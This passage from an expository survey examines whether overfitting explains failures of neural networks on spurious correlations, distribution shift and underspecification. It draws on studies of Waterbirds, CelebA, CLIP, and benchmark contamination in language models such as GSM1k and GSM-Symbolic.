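A shortcut gets some training examples wrong. For example, a bird classifier that relies on the background misclassifies ducks in woods, and each mistake adds to the training loss. A small network can reduce that loss only by learning a rule that also covers those ducks, such as one based on the bird's shape. A large network can instead memorise the few exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. So overfitting could strengthen a shortcut that it did not create. This may have happened in Shah and colleagues' networks, which kept using an unreliable simple feature and apparently memorised the examples it got wrong.

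### Waterbirds and blond celebrities

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested the idea on two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. The makers of Waterbirds cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans, so that 95% of the training birds match their background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Blond men make up about 1% of the data, so gender is a spurious feature.

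A classifier could get every blond man wrong and still be 99% accurate. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure the worst-group error, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature:

worst-group error = max over groups g of Pr[f(x) ≠ y | (x, y) is in group g]

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 56 images hardly count. The reweighted objective divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, p̂_g:

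L_rw(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) / p̂_g(i)

Each group then counts equally. One waterbird on land has as much weight as 62 landbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes with this objective. For CelebA, they varied the width of a convolutional network. For Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. The last column of the table gives the results of ordinary training.

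| Data | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | All sizes, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

These are worst-group errors on test images. The average test error fell as the models grew. The large models classified every training image correctly, including all the exceptions, but did worst on new images of blond men and of waterbirds on land. The best small models could not fit every training image. Their worst-group training errors were 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds, fairly close to their test errors.

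### Counting the examples to memorise

To find out when increasing model size hurts, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training points with 200 coordinates each. The first 100 are core features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance 100. The other 100 are spurious features, each equal to an attribute (also +1 or −1) plus noise of variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the points.

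Averaging 100 coordinates divides the noise variance by 100. The core average is therefore the label plus noise of variance 1, and its sign is wrong about 16% of the time. The spurious average gives the attribute almost without error, so a classifier that uses it is wrong almost only on the exceptions, which make up 10% of the data. To fit all 3,000 points, a model has to memorise about 480 of them if it relies on the core features, but only about 300 if it relies on the spurious ones.

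The proposed explanation is that training favours whichever solution needs less memorising. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, in which gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit every example with a fixed margin. Like Hao and Zhang's model, such a model memorises an example by putting weight on that example's own noise. Each memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared length of the weights, so the total added grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses a noisy core feature.

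In the experiments, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger size increased the error only when the majority groups were much larger than the minority groups and the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. When all groups were the same size, or when the spurious coordinates contained only noise, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that real core features may be more complex rather than noisier, a case their analysis does not cover.

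The linear model also explains why reweighting fails in large models. Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but it doesn't change the smallest model weights that fit every example. Discarding data works better because it changes how many examples each solution has to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set with reweighting.

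Remedies for overfitting help too. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used group DRO, which minimises the highest training loss among the groups. It failed with large networks until they added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst-performing group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### Shortcuts that need no memorisation

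The last column of the table is the main evidence against the critique's third premise. With ordinary training, small models that could not fit all the exceptions relied on the shortcut about as much as large ones did. A strong weight penalty did not reduce this reliance either. Overfitting undid the benefit of reweighting, but models relied on the shortcut even without overfitting.

The synthetic data show why. Since we know the distributions, we can work out the classifier with the lowest possible average error. It takes the sign of

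2 × core average + 2.2 × attribute

where 2.2 is the logarithm of 9, the odds that the attribute matches the label. This classifier has memorised nothing, yet it is wrong on 54% of the exceptions, compared with 7% of new points overall. A classifier that ignored the attribute would be wrong 16% of the time in every group. Anyone who asks for the lowest average error on these data is asking for the shortcut.

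In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several network designs on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They found that under ordinary training, too, larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A pretrained ResNet152's worst-group error on Waterbirds was about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18's. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, and Pham and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open.

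Regularisation can even create a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on core features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. With enough data and no penalty, the fitted weights differ from the true weights only by an error caused by label noise. This error averages zero, so on average the model does not rely on the spurious features.

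A penalty on squared weights changes that, because two moderate weights cost less than one large one. Take a core feature x and a spurious feature z, each with variance 1 and with correlation α between them. If the label equals x and the penalty has strength λ, the weight on z is

αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

The weight on the spurious feature is zero without a penalty. With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, it rises to 0.225, and the weight on x falls from 1 to 0.725. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. They also show that a model with many random features behaves like a linear one with an extra penalty that depends on the model's size. Size can therefore affect how much a model relies on spurious features even if it memorises no exceptions.

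The penalty helped Sagawa and Hashimoto because their training objective already prioritised the worst-performing group, and the penalty stopped the network from fitting every example, which would have left that priority with little effect. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, nothing in the objective discourages use of the shortcut.

### How much of the error is memorisation?

Comparing each group's training and test accuracy gives a rough answer for a particular network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports these accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds.

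| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap of 12 to 13 points in the two rare groups is a sign of memorisation, and the common groups have almost no gap. But the network also misclassified 52% of the landbirds on water in its training set. It cannot have memorised those photographs, so memorisation does not explain most of its errors on new photographs of landbirds on water. A network trained until it fits every exception would have a much wider gap, but it would not necessarily make more errors on new photographs.

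You et al. then looked for the neurons responsible. Switching off up to three of them changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in a rare group, but by at most about 2 points in a common one. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these neurons stored particular training images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CelebA, where it took fewer neurons to flip the network's answer on images from the minority group. Memorisation may not explain the whole effect, because the network's answer is easy to flip by any means on images it only just gets right.

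Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, make the strongest claim that memorisation worsens spurious correlations. In their example, the core feature determines the label, while a spurious feature matches it in 90% of training examples and is five times as large, so the model learns the spurious feature first. If the inputs contain no noise, the model has to use the core feature to fit the other 10%, the exceptions, and it eventually classifies new exceptions correctly. When each input also contains its own random noise, the model uses the noise to memorise the exceptions. Training then no longer pushes it to learn the core feature, and it fails on new exceptions. They prove both results for a linear model in the limit of a large training set.

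From this they conclude that spurious correlations do not always lead to poor generalisation on their own, and that the harm comes from combining them with memorisation. That is right for their example, but it depends on a core feature good enough to fit every training label. In Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic data the core feature is noisy, and the classifier with the best average performance uses the shortcut even without memorisation.

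Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds and found higher scores in the rare groups. Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each to predict the labels of the other half. It then increases the loss on the misclassified examples. Without using group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. These gains are large but weak evidence about the cause, because an earlier method reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA by using the same kind of held-out mistakes to guess the groups and then applying group DRO. Finding the exceptions and giving them more weight in training may matter more than preventing memorisation.

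A network can also memorise a background that has no relation to the label in the data at large. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, trained models on images of digits and objects surrounded by random noise. When shown only the noise from a training image, the models could often still give that image's label. For the models analysed in the paper, let g be the label of a training image and p the output the model would have given for it without training on it. Fitting the image moves the output by g − p, and a share γ of this move carries over to the background alone. If γ = 0.3 and g = 1, the background alone moves the output by 0.24 when p = 0.2, but by only 0.03 when p = 0.9. Models that generalise better therefore memorise less of these backgrounds. This is overfitting in the strict sense, but "spurious" here means unrelated to the label, whereas the water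 behind ducks is correlated with it.

### Networks that use the background also learn the bird

If memorising exceptions removed all pressure to learn the core feature, a network that relied on the background should be poor at recognising birds. To check this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds matched their background, then replaced the background of the test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

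| Training birds that match their background | Test images with backgrounds | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well when the background was removed. The network in the last row had no exceptions to memorise, and it relied on the background most. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the score for the bird plus the score for the background, so a strong background score can outweigh the bird's score even when the network has recognised the bird correctly.

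This suggested a remedy that takes little compute. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps to classify most of the images.

These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned bird shapes there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks trained from scratch on images like Shah and colleagues', which place a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as accurately as a network trained on that picture alone. The method no longer worked this well when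 the digit always matched and the lower picture was a car or a truck. It also did less to reduce reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted images raised the share of shape answers from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them gave 81%.

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned something about the task too. The Waterbirds networks had learned to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and gave the background too much weight when classifying images. This is still a serious fault, because a user sees only the answer. But fixing it takes a few hundred well-chosen images, whereas a network that had only memorised its training set would have to learn to tell the birds apart from scratch.

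### Making the exceptions count

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with a larger learning rate, meaning larger steps in gradient descent, relied less on spurious features. This held for several network designs, on artificial images and on CelebA and Waterbirds. In most of these experiments, training continued until the network classified every training example correctly, so networks with the same perfect fit differed in how much they used spurious features.

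Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps make a network's scores grow quickly while it still uses the shortcut, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. With two classes and a score of size k, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on an example the shortcut gets right and ln(1 + eᵏ) on one it gets wrong. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions. They supply about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 but 95% at k = 5, so training then mostly reduces the loss on them. With small steps, there is less pressure to drop the shortcut, and the network can keep it while memorising the exceptions. Across data sets, accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation was higher when the exceptions' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. The researchers say that this is still far from a complete explanation.

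Memorisation can also help to find the images worth training on. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) point out that the usual difficulty scores mix up the bird and the background, so an ordinary duck in a wood can score as harder than an unusual duck on a lake. They train one network to learn the shortcut, by giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it, and a second to learn what the first missed. For each network, they add up an image's loss over training, which approximates the memorisation score with less computation. This gives each image one score for how hard its background is and another for how hard its bird is.

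Fazla and Hashemi use the two scores to choose a varied set of images without knowing which group each image belongs to. Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over the same training on the full set. Their criticism of single scores also applies to the evidence from Bayat and colleagues, because a duck in a wood may have a high memorisation score only because the network has learned to associate ducks with water.

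## Accuracy on data from a different distribution

The bird classifier that relies on the background would do badly on photos from a lake where the ducks nest in woods. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on comes from a different source than its training data. If networks' test scores are due to overfitting, those scores should be poor predictors of accuracy after a shift.

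### Four kinds of shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability of input x with label y. Parts of this distribution can change while others stay the same.

- The inputs change: p(x) differs, but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. A wildlife classifier may meet photographs from a new camera with a different angle and lighting, but a zebra is still a zebra.
- The label frequencies change: p(y) differs, but the inputs within each class look the same. A pneumonia detector may move to a hospital where fewer patients have pneumonia.
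- The link between input and label changes: p(y | x) differs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a text classifier that learned to use a cue about an actor. It was 87.0% accurate when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when the cue contradicted it.
- The shares of subgroups change, but each subgroup stays as it was. Suppose a classifier gets 96% of waterbirds on water right, but only 57% of waterbirds on land. If the share on land rises from 5% to 50%, its accuracy on waterbirds falls from 94% to about 77%.

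Label frequencies alone can make a well-fitted model wrong. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a patient with the shadow has it is

(0.34 × 0.8) / (0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.1) ≈ 0.80

At a hospital where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the same shadow means a chance of only 0.07.

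Terminology varies between papers. Barsbey and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for a change in label frequencies and "mechanism shift" for a change in what the inputs of each class look like. A real change of setting, such as a move to a new hospital, usually combines several kinds of shift.

### What overfitting would predict

Overfitting in the strict sense lowers accuracy on new data from the same source, so an ordinary test set reveals it. Overfitting can explain failures on data from a different distribution only in a broader sense, where networks get high test scores by fitting details peculiar to one data set. If that is happening, higher accuracy on the original test set should eventually stop bringing higher accuracy on new data. Flexible models should also lose more accuracy on the new data than simple models with the same original score, and early stopping should help more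 on the new data than on the original test set.

The rebuilt ImageNet test set showed no such pattern, but its makers had copied the original procedure as closely as they could. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under a wider range of conditions, 213 in all. One of their test sets was ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit).

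Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found the same regularity for several other tasks.

| Training source | New source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
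| Wildlife cameras | Cameras elsewhere, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras elsewhere, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Simple, older methods, including logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour rule, fell on the same line as deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied the regularisation, the length of training and the number of training images. Each change moved models along the line but not off it. Networks did about as well on the new data as their test scores predicted, whether they were halfway through training or fully trained. This is strong evidence against the broader claim, at least for these shifts.

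### The line and effective robustness

The relation is straight only on a stretched scale. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The fitted line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 61%.

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that could produce such a line. Two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with noise σ in every direction. After the shift, the distance between the centres is α times as large and the noise γ times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier, the line then has a = 0 and b = α/γ, with an error that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The random movement hardly matters, because in high dimensions a random direction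 is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. An adversary who knew the weights could choose a direction that breaks the relation completely, which is one reason why a classifier can follow the line and still have adversarial examples.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data should get about 81.5% on the new data, since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, and Φ(0.90) is about 0.815. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data should get 87.5%.

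Taori and colleagues use such a baseline to separate robustness from plain accuracy. If β(x) is the new accuracy that the line predicts from an original accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(original accuracy of f)

Suppose model A scores 90% on the original data and 86% on the new data, while model B scores 95% and 87.5%. B does better on the new data, but only as well as its original score predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. A scores 4.5 points higher on the new data than its original score predicts, so its effective robustness is 4.5 points, and something about A helps it with the shift in particular.

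Few methods had this effect. Taori and colleagues included 86 models designed to be robust to changes such as blur, noise or adversarial attacks. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Adversarially trained models did have effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they were still less accurate on those frames than standard models.

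Only larger and more varied training data helped across several distribution shifts, and it did not help reliably. One model trained on 300 million images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on the rebuilt test set, compared with an expected loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected.

A line below the diagonal still means that models lose accuracy, whereas people score about equally well on the two ImageNet test sets. Part of the loss comes from training on one source. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of it, without further training. These models lost less accuracy on the rebuilt version than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. But learning a pattern that holds throughout CIFAR-10 is different from fitting noise in one sample.

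### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' data is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from random guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation between accuracy at the old hospitals and at the new one in the same collection. They took ten networks that differed only in their random start and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they trained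 24 last layers at once with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a much wider range of models. In four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds, they found inverse relations of varying strength.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse relation because of how they chose models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band and the relation was no longer visible. Researchers who select models by their score on the original distribution can likewise discard the ones that would do best after the shift.

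Adding a spurious feature whose link to the label changes can lower a model's error on the original distribution and raise it on the new one. Teney and colleagues prove this for a linear model. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* shows the same trade-off in the text classifier with the actor cue. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which favours cues whose link to the label stays the same across several training sources. Invariant risk minimisation reached 72.6% accuracy when the cue agreed with the label, 14 points below ordinary training, and 67.1% when the cue contradicted it, almost 10 points above.

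Accuracy on unseen images from the old hospitals was still rising, so this was not overfitting in the strict sense, although Teney and colleagues describe such models as overfitting to the original distribution.

Fitting noise can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together be enough to make accuracy on the two distributions move in opposite directions. The linear predictor that stored label noise in 100,000 irrelevant coordinates illustrates how noise can do harm after a shift. Storing the noise added only 0.01 to its squared error, but this added error is proportional to the coordinates' variance. If the variance is a hundred times larger at a new source, the same weights add a squared error of 1, and testing at the original source would have revealed almost none of the problem.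 This is the strongest case for the overfitting account, but it requires both noisy labels and a shift that increases the irrelevant variation.

Accuracy is also hard to predict under shifts that involve strong spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. The methods failed when the subgroups came from a strong spurious correlation, but not when another image collection was split by class, which creates subgroups without such a correlation.

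### When the data do not decide

Even models from the same training procedure can perform differently on data from a new distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

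Their simplest example is an epidemic. People infect others at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D individually. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both models fit the early data perfectly, but the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 58%. A fitting program may return either one, depending on its starting values.

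D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in real networks by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly helped to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, another test set, the spread was only about twice as large as on ImageNet, so the size of the spread depends strongly on how the test images differ from the training images.

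Ten networks that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their performance varied more from network to network on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks assigned similar probabilities of disease to images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different probabilities to images from the new type.

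Underspecification differs from overfitting because these models all do equally well on new data from the training distribution. More data of the same kind may not show which model to choose, just as more precise early case counts would not make it possible to estimate β and D separately. Extra parameters make underspecification more likely because they allow more ways to fit the data, but it also occurs in the epidemic model, which has only two parameters and no noise.

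Some of the networks really were better than others on ObjectNet. If they had been equally good and differed only in which images they got wrong, chance would have made their scores vary by a predictable amount. The variation was about that size on ImageNet (p = 0.20) but larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002). The random seed determines which network someone gets, because nothing in the training data or the test score favours one over another.

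D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model must use a spurious feature to get the best possible score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a classifier that ignores the ink loses useful information. In such cases, identically trained networks should all rely on the spurious feature. When a problem is underspecified, another network may score equally well and behave better, and a developer can look for it by testing networks under the conditions that matter.

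### CLIP and the web's pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web, was the first model to rise far above the line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted test sets. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial changes, which are a separate problem.

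Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function. Earlier work had shown that training on random subsets of a data set moves models along the line, so the number of images alone was an unlikely cause. To test captions, they recovered from Flickr the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs.

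Fang and colleagues then took a more varied set of 15 million pictures from Flickr and trained a network on the images alone. To teach it the ImageNet classes, they used only pictures whose text contained exactly one class name. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images with their captions. Prompts and the loss function also made little difference. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training images.

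But variety in the training data can help in two ways. A model that has seen many styles may learn what a dog looks like in any style, including new ones. Or the web may contain so many sketches of dogs that a test set of sketches is no longer new to the model.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on new kinds of images mainly because its training data contains similar ones. They started with 200 million web images plus the ImageNet training set, and removed the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. The trend line for ImageNet models predicted about 14%. They took this as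 evidence that CLIP learns more general features from large and varied data.

A year later, a team with several of the same members disputed that reading, because a training set without close matches to the test sketches can still contain millions of other drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Using the classifier, they found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of a training set from the earlier study, even after close matches to all six of that study's test sets had been removed.

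They then trained CLIP models, each on a different mixture of 57 million images. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training set contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding photographs does not seem to close the gap. More photographs did help a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

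Neither experiment shows whether training on many styles can help a model recognize images in a style it has never seen. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by controlling which styles and classes appeared in training. They tested every model on sketches of the same classes and kept the training sets about the same size.

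| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not in that list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

More varied training images alone closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. This gain was extrapolation, because the images added to train the models in the second row included no sketches. Closing the rest of the gap required adding sketches.

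In the middle rows, training on sketches of some classes surprisingly made the model slightly worse on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches show certain classes, the model can treat being a sketch as evidence for those classes. When they trained it instead on sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by almost 9 points. Even varied training data did not help with very simple line drawings from a game. They found that the network processed these drawings with few of the internal features it used for other styles.

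Broad data therefore does teach a model to extrapolate somewhat, but much of CLIP's success on sketches comes from having seen sketches. A model trained only on photographs does well on new photographs, so its failure on sketches is not overfitting. The rule it learned does not extend to sketches, and developers have mostly dealt with this kind of failure by widening the training data. Researchers need to know what a model was trained on to tell whether it is extrapolating or has seen similar images before. Developers of the leading commercial multimodal models, which handle both images and text, do not publish their training sets, so a high score on an unusual style does not show whether the style was new to the model.

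## Language models: recalled answers and new problems

A language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The collection is far larger than the model can store, so the model cannot memorise most of the chance patterns in it. Critics therefore worry instead that test questions may be on the web, so a model could recall the answers, or match a new question to a familiar form and copy the usual steps. Outsiders can rarely check this without seeing the training data.

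### How much a leaked test inflates a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a share c of the test questions leaked and the model recalls the answers to all of them. If it would have solved a share a of the questions without help, its score is

c + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − a)

With a = 0.80 and c = 0.40, the score is 88%, which is 8 points too high. If a model can solve 95% of the questions without recall, even a complete leak adds only 5 points. A small inflation therefore means that the score is close to what the model can do without recall, which is the point in dispute, but many questions may still have leaked.

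### New school problems

The test that attracted most suspicion was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new test, GSM1k, to see how much of that performance was recall.

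The researchers paid people to write 2,108 problems without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. After a quality check, they also dropped some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205. People could hardly tell the new problems from GSM8K's: when they tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both tests.

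Later models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models with clear drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that had only stored answers would have solved hardly any.

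The best models may have lost so little accuracy because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose accuracy didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

Leaked questions were probably not the only cause of the drops in accuracy. Models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so the team compared the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions with its drop in accuracy on GSM1k. The rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability, and their published training data included a few of them, but their accuracy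 barely dropped. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. Choosing versions by their score is the kind of overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for in image classifiers.

Some estimates of contamination are much higher. *DCR* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8K and adjusted its accuracy down to 38.0%. Such a large correction is right only if the model could not have solved the leaked problems without having seen them, but the GSM1k results suggest that models often can.

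### The same problems with other numbers

To test for recall, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and versions with one extra clause meant to be irrelevant. The table gives the accuracy of 5 of the 25 models.

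| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

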